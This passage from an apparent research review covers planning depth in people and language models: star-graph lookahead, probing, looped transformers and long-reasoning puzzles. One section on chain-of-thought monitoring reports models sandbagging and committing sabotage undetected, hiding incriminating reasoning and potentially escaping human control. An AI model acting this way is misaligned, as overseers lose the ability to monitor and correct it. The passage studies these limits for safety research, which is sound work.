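Other evidence is harder to explain by blame, because it comes from a situation in which nobody was at fault. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes a study in which Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner asked people about a pan of water in a closed room. People often said that one quantity, such as air temperature, affected a second and that the second affected a third, but that the first had no effect on the third.

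People make the opposite mistake when they learn about an unfamiliar system by watching how it behaves. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* reports that when X affected Z only through Y, participants tended to add a direct link from X to Z. They judged such cases correctly only 16% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In another study that Johnson and Ahn describe, people who learned separately that A goes with B and that B goes with C also expected A to go with C. Since people can join links, the difficulty with wine and dreams seems to come from the way they store what they already know. It could cause a planner to overlook a solution even when they know each part of it.

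Some chains also require imagining movement. In an experiment by Mary Hegarty, which Johnson and Ahn also describe, people looked at diagrams of pulleys and said which way one pulley would turn when someone pulled the rope. They took longer when more parts lay between the rope and that pulley. They seem to have followed the movement from one part to the next instead of picturing the whole machine at once.

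*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) tested this limit directly in nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched a bouncing ball disappear and had to judge when it would have hit the ground. They did well with one ball but badly with two. Their answers for two balls best fitted a model that moves only one ball at a time. Tracking two balls was a little easier when they moved together, but still much harder than when they stayed visible. Ullman says in the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) that he and Balaban had expected a limit of three or four, and that offering people money for correct answers didn't seem to help.

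This is a limit on how many things a person can imagine moving at once, which is different from planning depth. Someone who can imagine only one moving object can still follow a stick to a stone and then the stone to a platform, because they move one at a time. A plan in which two things must arrive at the same time would be much harder to work out in the head.

### How people reach further

People nevertheless build ships and run ten-year research programmes, partly by dividing problems into parts. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Faulkner and colleagues, 2015) describes how people break hard tasks into simpler subtasks, which reduces the search. The gem problems offer some evidence of this, since people turned back more often when a problem was both large and deep. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people may plan the whole path on a small grid, but only part of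 it at a time on a large and difficult one. Such subgoals let a person finish a long path with fairly shallow plans, as long as they can go back after a mistake.

Another way is to keep things in view instead of in the head. According to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, people can follow around four moving objects on a screen but only one in the imagination. Adults in the tool experiment were more than twice as likely to choose both tools when they could see the tube. Martin-Ordas thinks not having to remember the problem left them more capacity for planning. A list or a drawing should help for the same reason, though neither experiment gave people pen and paper. An engineer who has drawn 12 pulleys can work out the fifth without remembering what the first four do.

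People also rely on what others have worked out. They are bad at discovering even small causal systems alone. In an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues that Johnson and Ahn describe, people experimented with three variables to find out which affected which. They picked the right arrangement out of 18 in 33% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. Johnson and Ahn doubt that people learn most of what they know about causes this way, and point to teaching and other people's accounts as further sources.

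A planner can rely on other people to have such knowledge. Someone planning a house can treat "the plumber puts in the toilet" as a single step, and the plumber can treat making the toilet as a single step too. Each person then needs to look only a few steps ahead in their own part of the job, although somebody still has to make sure the parts fit together.

People often don't notice how much they are leaving to others. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood familiar devices, including a flush toilet, and then had them explain in detail how the devices work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding much lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of how things work far more than their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capital cities, or of procedures, such as baking biscuits. A planner who makes the same mistake could easily treat a difficult part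 of a project as a single simple step, and might find out only when someone asks how that part is supposed to work.

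## Looking for lookahead inside neural networks

The reasoning steps a language model writes out are easy to count, but it is harder to tell how many steps it can work out before it writes anything. To find out, researchers either stop the model from writing notes and see which problems it still solves, or record the numbers inside the network while it works and look for signs of a plan.

### A puzzle that guessing can't solve

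Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, took the first approach. They used a kind of map called a star graph, which has a starting point in the middle and branches of equal length. This one has three branches:

```
      ┌── 14 ── 3 ─── 9
 7 ───┼── 5 ─── 12 ── 2
      └── 11 ── 8 ─── 6
```

Suppose the network has to find the route from 7 to 2. Its answer should be the first number after 7 on that route, which is 5. The network is given the drawing only as a shuffled list of connections: 12–2, 7–11, 3–9, 5–12, 8–6, 7–14, 14–3, 11–8, 7–5.

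Every graph has new random numbers and the branches all look alike, so nothing about 14, 5 and 11 shows which of them leads to 2. A network that has only learned to name a neighbour of 7 will be right a third of the time. To do better, it has to link the two ends of a branch. The simplest way is to start at the target and trace the branch back from 2 to 12, from 12 to 5, and from 5 to 7. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis count this as three steps, one for each connection. They left out two-step graphs because the answer there is next to the target, so a network can just copy it.

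The network has to answer at once, so it must do all the linking in a single forward pass. With *k* branches, guessing is right 1/*k* of the time, and the researchers adjusted the scores for this:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A skill of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They credited a network with a given depth if it beat guessing on even one of these five kinds of graph, by a margin that would occur by luck at most once in 100,000 tests.

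| Network | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Extra training (fine-tuning) on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best models fine-tuned on shorter graphs | None on graphs this deep | 8 |
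| Qwen models allowed to write the steps | Fine-tuning on written solutions | 20, the most anyone tried |

GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million weights, but it learned to look only two steps further ahead. Size helped more with the number of branches. The small transformer couldn't learn graphs with ten branches even at three steps, while the fine-tuned language models learned them easily.

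A small change in the graph could drop either model's accuracy to chance. The small transformer was perfect on three-step graphs with up to five branches but no better than chance on any four-step graph. On five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two, three or ten. There is no obvious reason why two branches should be harder than four, so luck in training may have played a part.

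The figures for the largest models are less certain. GPT-4o learned from only 100 graphs, and the researchers can't rule out that it would have looked further ahead with more. The strict threshold also misses some ability. At six steps without examples, GPT-5.4 fell short of it on each of the five kinds of graph, but the researchers tested only 100 graphs of each kind. Across all 500 graphs, its scores amount to about 207 correct answers, while guessing would give about 138. That difference is far too large to be luck, so GPT-5.4 could sometimes look six steps ahead without examples.

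### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Two earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers completely failed to learn to plan on star graphs. But in 2025, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass, almost without error.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis think the difference comes from training. Saparov's team mixed easy problems with hard ones, so a network could first learn to trace a short path, and each longer path then needed only one more round of the same operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't mix in easier problems, and they didn't test the shortest paths, which the small transformer in the new study learned.

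Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each network on graphs of a single depth, so it couldn't build up from easier ones. If the depth is six, a network that traces the path halfway back from the target still has no basis for choosing which neighbour of the start to name. It scores no better than a network that traces nothing, so training has no partial success to build on. Toolmakers who had to find a 20-step procedure all at once would have the same problem.

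Several results suggest that the networks had more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. The small transformer still couldn't plan more than three steps ahead when it had two or four times as many layers. Language models trained directly on six-step graphs never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step graphs could solve some problems with six, seven and eight steps. The researchers also taught the small transformer to write out the path, then removed the written steps one at a time during training. By the end it could handle six steps without writing them out, though only on graphs with two branches.

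The successful networks seem to have worked backwards from the target. In the small transformer, early layers used connections near the target and later layers used connections nearer the start. On longer paths than it had trained on, 95% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes were numbers on the right branch but too far from the start, such as 12 instead of 5 in the drawing, because it had stopped tracing back too soon.

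Writing removes most of the difficulty. After about 20 training updates on written solutions, the Qwen models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly.

### What hidden states reveal

The other approach is to look inside the network. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate network that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. If a probe can predict from an early hidden state what the model will write much later, that hidden state already contained some information about the later text.

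Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on two models that were writing out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on these tasks. The probes had to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

In one task, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a list and says whether the total is odd or even. The probe's accuracy at predicting the answer hardly rose above the 50% expected from guessing until the count was complete:

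| Point in the written count | Smaller model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left | 51% | 52% |
| One digit left | 51% | 51% |
| No digits left | 97% | 94% |

With one digit left, the model had to look only one step ahead to anticipate the result, and that digit was already in its prompt. But it didn't need to look ahead, because it was about to write down the next step anyway. Similarly, adults in the tool experiment often didn't plan both steps when they could go back for another tool. The result shows how little these models look ahead when they can write down their steps, which may be less than they could if they had to.

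Predictions of the next few tokens also got worse with distance. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell, especially on general knowledge questions, but less on repetitive tasks such as counting digits. The probes also predicted the length of the count quite well, probably because longer lists take longer to count. They did badly on a task where the length of the reasoning didn't depend on the length of the input.

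The probes could often predict the final answer to general-knowledge questions from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues therefore interpret them as a vague first impression rather than the result of a plan.

A probe can also miss a plan that the model later drops. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that this explains why language models seem short-sighted. In this theory, a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its first plan relies heavily on general expectations from training. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and the plan shifts, then settles.

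In one experiment, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, listed 60 guesses at the heights of random adults in the UK. A probe then used the model's hidden state at each comma to predict the third number after it. The predictions improved as the list grew, and by the end they explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's. This fits the theory, but the models always output their most probable next token, and lists made that way can fall into a repeating pattern. A probe could predict such a pattern even if the model had planned nothing.

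In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers scattered around an average and had to continue the list. Their first numbers were often pulled towards about −30, and later ones moved back towards the true average. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but 9.4 when Llama continued a list it had written itself. But across the seven averages tested, Llama's first number was clearly closer to the true average after its own list for three and clearly further away for two. For Qwen, it made no clear difference who had written the list.

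### Plans that affect the output

Even a very accurate probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects. To test that, researchers can alter the hidden states and see whether the output changes as it would if the model were using that information to plan.

In 2025, Anthropic looked for lookahead in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found internal activity representing the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which showed that the planned ending had shaped the words leading up to it.

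The planning horizon here is a whole line of verse, but the planning depth could be just one step. The model may pick the last word and then write towards it one word at a time, without first working out the words in between.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for the same kind of planning in Qwen3 models of different sizes. To count as a plan, an internal representation has to cause a particular later word and also shape the text before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This planning ability increases with model size. The models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

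Game-playing networks provide better evidence of depth, because a good move depends on the moves that will follow. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally searches through possible moves, but its network can choose a move in a single pass. When the researchers altered the network's internal numbers for the square where a later move would land, its choice of the current move often got much worse. In positions with one clearly best line, a probe could predict the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions.

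In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban-playing network that runs several rounds of internal processing before each move. They could predict from its hidden states which way it would later push the boxes, and they could change its route by altering those states. Extra rounds before the first move improved its plans. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which seems to give it time to plan.

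These networks learned to search internally from training on games that reward foresight, without anyone programming them to. Language models mostly learn to predict the next token, so their training does less to encourage looking further ahead. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues tried to change this with a model that, at chosen points, feeds its hidden states back into itself several times before writing a token. They trained these extra states to predict later tokens.

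The paper illustrates the benefit with a small Sudoku whose first empty square could hold a 1 or a 3. A later square can only hold a 3, so the first must hold a 1, but a model that fills in the squares in order has to choose before it reaches the later square. On full-sized Sudokus, the new training raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%. A model that got the same number of extra tokens to process, but no training in looking ahead, stayed at 12.5%. On mazes, the gain was only three percentage points.

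### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis thought their depth limit was unlikely to disappear suddenly in the most capable models. In September 2026, five months after their paper, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, without writing any reasoning, got every question right on a test requiring up to ten look-ups in a row. Tracing a branch of a star graph back from the target is also a series of look-ups, though this test didn't use star graphs.

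The same analysis puts Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. Astra's ability was also very uneven. It solved only 31% of the Sudokus and 15% of the puzzles in KenKen, a similar number game, though many of these puzzles take people a few minutes.

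Subramani tested Astra informally with 24 made-up prompts, most of which required several facts in a row. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Other versions make the model work out the city first:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Links, starting from the first clue | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
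|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each version was run on the models only 20 or 50 times, and a model could sometimes get the answer without going through every link. Still, Astra clearly did much better than its predecessor, Sol, and Astra's accuracy fell as the chain got longer. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. These links and Astra's ten look-ups in the other test are both silent steps, but recalling an obscure fact is evidently harder than doing one of those look-ups.

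A change in design may be part of the reason. According to news reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight looped transformer, has 22 layers and uses each twice, for 44 rounds of processing. Raschka, who explains the technique in his magazine, thinks Astra very likely uses it but notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

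Subramani suspects that even one extra loop could help a lot. If a transformer retrieves facts mainly in its early layers, it may work out that the city is Belgrade too late to look up the airport. A second pass gives it another chance. But Astra also benefited from extra tokens that carried no information. When the researchers who estimated the time horizon added 500 counting tokens to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Such tokens add no serial steps, so silent ability must depend on more than the number of serial steps.

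### Do deep plans have to be written out?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis think their results support monitoring AI by reading its chain of thought. If a model can look only a few steps ahead without writing, a long harmful plan would have to appear in its written reasoning, where a person or another program could notice it. They cite work by Scott Emmons and colleagues suggesting that when a model can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning tends to be faithful to what the model is doing.

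The argument is strongest for long chains without shortcuts. The Qwen models managed at most eight steps without writing and at least 20 with it, and even Astra usually failed when Subramani's question had six links. But the evidence doesn't establish five or seven steps as a fixed limit. Ordinary training text contains problems of every length, so it is probably more like Saparov's mixture of easy and hard problems than like training at a single depth.

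Graph puzzles also leave out much of what makes planning hard. The model has a complete map, every step is the same operation, and only one route leads to the target. Someone planning a business has to think of the options, estimate their costs and guess how other people will react. But real tasks can also be easier than graph puzzles in some ways. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis acknowledge that theorem proving and programming may offer clues that reduce the need for search. A single step can also be a learned routine, such as setting up a web server, so a plan with five steps could involve hundreds of actions.

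Some harmful behaviour needs very little planning. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes no more than about three links, while escaping from human control would take many. Even a long scheme might not need a deep plan if the model plans as it goes, and a monitor might then find no complete plan in the written reasoning.

A model could also leave incriminating steps out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks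 that need less reasoning.

Future designs could weaken the argument further by adding more loops, which would allow more silent steps. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people can't follow their models' reasoning at all.

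## Tests of long written reasoning

In the graph puzzles of the last section, language models that could write down their steps traced 20-step paths almost perfectly. Other researchers have given models tasks with hundreds, thousands or a million steps, and the models still fail at many of them when they write everything out.

A long written solution can go wrong in three ways. The model may never find a plan that works. It may have a plan but lose track of the state, meaning how things stand after the steps so far. Or it may know both the plan and the state and still make a mistake carrying out a step. Any of these makes the solution wrong, but giving the model a plan helps only with the first.

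### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 20 take more than a million. However many disks there are, a simple rule gives the next move at every point.

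In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A program checked every move. Claude was almost always right with 5 disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8, and with a few more disks they never succeeded. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit.

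The models did no better when the prompt gave them the method, so their difficulty wasn't in finding a plan. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, lost track of the state while trying to solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but its 23rd broke the rules by putting disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. Forty lines later, the model wrote that all the disks had been moved.

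Many readers took the Apple study as proof that language models can't really reason. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers had counted these cases as failures by the models.

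Lawsen's other objection was that some of the puzzles required very long answers. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude could write. Some models had stopped partway, with a note that continuing would make the answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

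Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that output limits can't explain the failures with 8 disks, where a full answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. In those failures, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, and cutting an answer short to save space wouldn't explain an illegal move before the cutoff.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

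On River Crossing, the same model easily solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 correct moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The hard part of this puzzle is finding a plan that works, and the plan's length hardly matters.

So Lawsen was right about the impossible crossings and the tallest towers, but the errors with 8 disks were real. Those errors were also specific to particular models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model released later the same year, solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi problems without help.

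The sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a constant error rate can produce a steep drop. The solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so a model that gets each move right with a probability of 99.5% would solve 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8, 8% with 9 and fewer than 1% with 10.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these failures, however. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. Zhao's reasoning models, described earlier, also did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer.

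*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with nine puzzles and newer models. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved every logic puzzle up to level six, while most of the other models started failing at level three. If each model had one general limit on the length of its reasoning, the same models should have done best on both kinds of puzzle.

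### Following a plan that someone else supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If *apple* is 12 and *chair* is −40, the total is 12 after *apple* and −28 after *chair*.

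The models in the first experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant reliability of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong sums, the most likely continuation may well be another wrong sum.

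Larger models handled a long record better than smaller ones did, but not a record full of errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning, however, were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

In a second experiment, the model got a long list of words at once and had to give the total. The researchers looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer immediately managed six words at most. Reasoning models got much further, and the last column shows how reliable each step would have to be if all steps were equally hard:

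| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed a list 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their reliability per step differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is why Sinha and colleagues think that tests with short questions can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

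The experiment measures plan length but not planning depth, which could be zero. Its task is also easier than most long tasks, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts. A model can add the words' values in groups and add the subtotals, and a mistake in looking up one word doesn't affect how it handles the next.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model, gpt-4.1-mini, is small and has no special training in reasoning. The final sequence contained no mistakes because the researchers had dealt with each of the three kinds of failure separately.

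They put the method in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find a plan. To keep it from losing track, they used a fresh call for every move, so it never had to remember or reread its earlier work. Each call received only the method, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position.

That left slips, which the researchers removed by voting. For each move they collected answers until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote goes wrong with probability

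1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))³)

For *p* = 0.999, the chance that voting picks a wrong move at any given step is about one in a billion, so the chance of a wrong move anywhere in the puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, a model with the same reliability would have practically no chance of finishing.

The calculation assumes the answers are independent. Meyerson and colleagues therefore also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since a rambling answer suggested the model had become confused. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

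Other experiments suggest that writing the state down helps. In a test by Pai and Xian with 196 tool calls that depended on one another, models lost track of which round they were in when they had to infer it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the models wrote out a counter each time, and the count stayed correct.

Voting fails when a model prefers the wrong answer. If *p* is 0.4, the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time, and requiring a bigger lead lowers that share further. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found moves on which models prefer the wrong answer in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces have to change places along a row of squares. Here too the prompt contained the method, so the mistakes were slips in execution, but they were not random. The models were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than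 half the time on a few hard ones.

With one call per move and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces of each colour, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. The puzzle with 16 was easier than the one with 15 because it happened to contain no move that the model consistently got wrong. The hard moves differed from model to model, so a second model might catch many of the first one's mistakes.

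Pushkin and Abbé's solution was to have the model look further ahead. When its answers for a move disagreed, they asked it for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and chose the move by a vote among these longer answers. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model may then detect the mistake and revise the move. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles with 15 pieces of each colour, and the older o4-mini's success rate on puzzles with 13 of each colour rose from 0% to 76%.

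### Errors that grow with length

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report a much lower limit than Sinha and colleagues. In their main test, the model had to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. To turn C A B into A B C, for example, it could swap the first two items to get A C B and then swap the last two. The researchers measured difficulty by the smallest number of swaps needed. The model could write at any length, and it succeeded only if its swaps produced exactly the right order.

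GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps. If every swap were equally reliable, this would mean a reliability of about 97.5% per swap, and the success rate would be 0.78³ for 30 swaps and 0.78⁵ for 50:

| Swaps needed | GPT-4o's success rate | Expected if the error rate stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 34% | 47% |
| 50 | Under 10% | 29% |

The model did much worse than expected, so its error rate rises with length. The drop from 78% to 34% implies an error rate of about 4% for each additional swap, and the drop from 34% to under 10% implies a rate of about 6% or more. Guo and colleagues describe this with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Their formula gives success rates of 78%, 35% and 11%, but they chose its numbers to fit these results.

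They blame the transformer's attention mechanism, arguing that as the text grows, attention spreads over more of it and picks out the current state less sharply. They found that attention does spread out as the reasoning gets longer, but by their own calculation, the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They did not measure the effect that would have to explain the rest.

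Longer lists may be part of the reason, because each step may be harder when the model has more items to keep track of. Two orders of eight items are never more than 28 swaps apart, so a puzzle that needs 30 or 50 swaps must have 12 or 16 items.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) points to another reason why assuming a constant error rate is too optimistic. The model reads its own earlier text as it works, so a mistake leads to more mistakes. This makes failed attempts worse and harder to rescue, but it can't explain why fewer attempts are free of error than a constant rate predicts, since the effect only starts after the first mistake.

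Guo and colleagues call the number of steps at which success falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. It ranged from 19 to 31 for the main models they tested, including 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for o3 and 31 for o3-mini. On tasks from programming, web navigation and database queries, the horizon was between 19 and 26 for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. By their formula, GPT-4o could manage only two or three steps with 95% success.

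Guo and colleagues tried to raise the limit without tools. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point, and telling them how many swaps they needed added about six. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions also added only about one point. They see this as evidence of a limit built into the architecture, but a result from one small model is weak evidence. Even smaller transformers trained by He and colleagues made no mistakes in 128 rearrangements of five items when they wrote down each new order. Five items are easier to track than 16, but the result shows that transformers have no general limit of about 20 exact steps.

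The findings also depend on which models were tested. The most striking figures come from GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from 2024. The newest of the 12 models was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these models might do better with more effort.

In 35% of the failed attempts, the model mixed up the positions of items, which is a failure to keep track of the state. It carried out a swap incorrectly in 27%, stopped too early in 21%, got stuck in a loop in 11% and lost track of the puzzle completely in the remaining 6%.

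### Handing the work to a program

A simple search program solves each of these puzzles in less than a tenth of a second. When Guo and colleagues gave the models access to one, success on puzzles of more than 20 swaps rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the puzzle to the program or reading its answer. In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues advise handing any exact task of more than about 20 steps to a program. They say they would change their minds if a model did equally well beyond that point without tools.

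Their results also support using a program for shorter puzzles, since using one gave better results at every length they measured. But the comparison overstates how useful a program usually is, because this one solved the entire puzzle and left the model only copying to do. Real projects seldom come with such a program. Somebody has to turn the problem into exact rules first, and for many plans, such as opening a restaurant, nobody knows how to do that.

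Language models can do some of this translation. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* uses several AI agents to express a problem in PDDL, a formal language used by planning programs. This raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi from 73% to 91%.

Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools on purpose. They compare a model that uses a program to a student who lets software do the integrals in a maths exam and so gets the right answers without showing any understanding of them. This is a fair point about tests of reasoning, but forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do depend more on whether the work gets done. A model that can write a correct program for 15 disks doesn't need to list all 32,767 moves.

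### Chains of cause and effect

Unlike puzzles, which have exact rules, most plans depend on ordinary knowledge of what causes what. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) tested language models on short stories in which each event causes the next. The models had more trouble when a story told the events in reverse order or when its causes contradicted common knowledge. In these stories, accuracy also tended to fall as the number of events grew, but it often stayed high when the model first extracted a diagram of which event caused which and then used it to answer. The models tested are now old, but writing the state down in a form that is easy to use is the same remedy as in the puzzles.

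In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), language models filled in the missing steps between a cause and an effect from debates about climate change. For some models, the links in longer chains were less likely to be causal, while for others the relationship was weak or reversed. The links were also judged by language models, so the scores partly depend on the standard those models used for causality.

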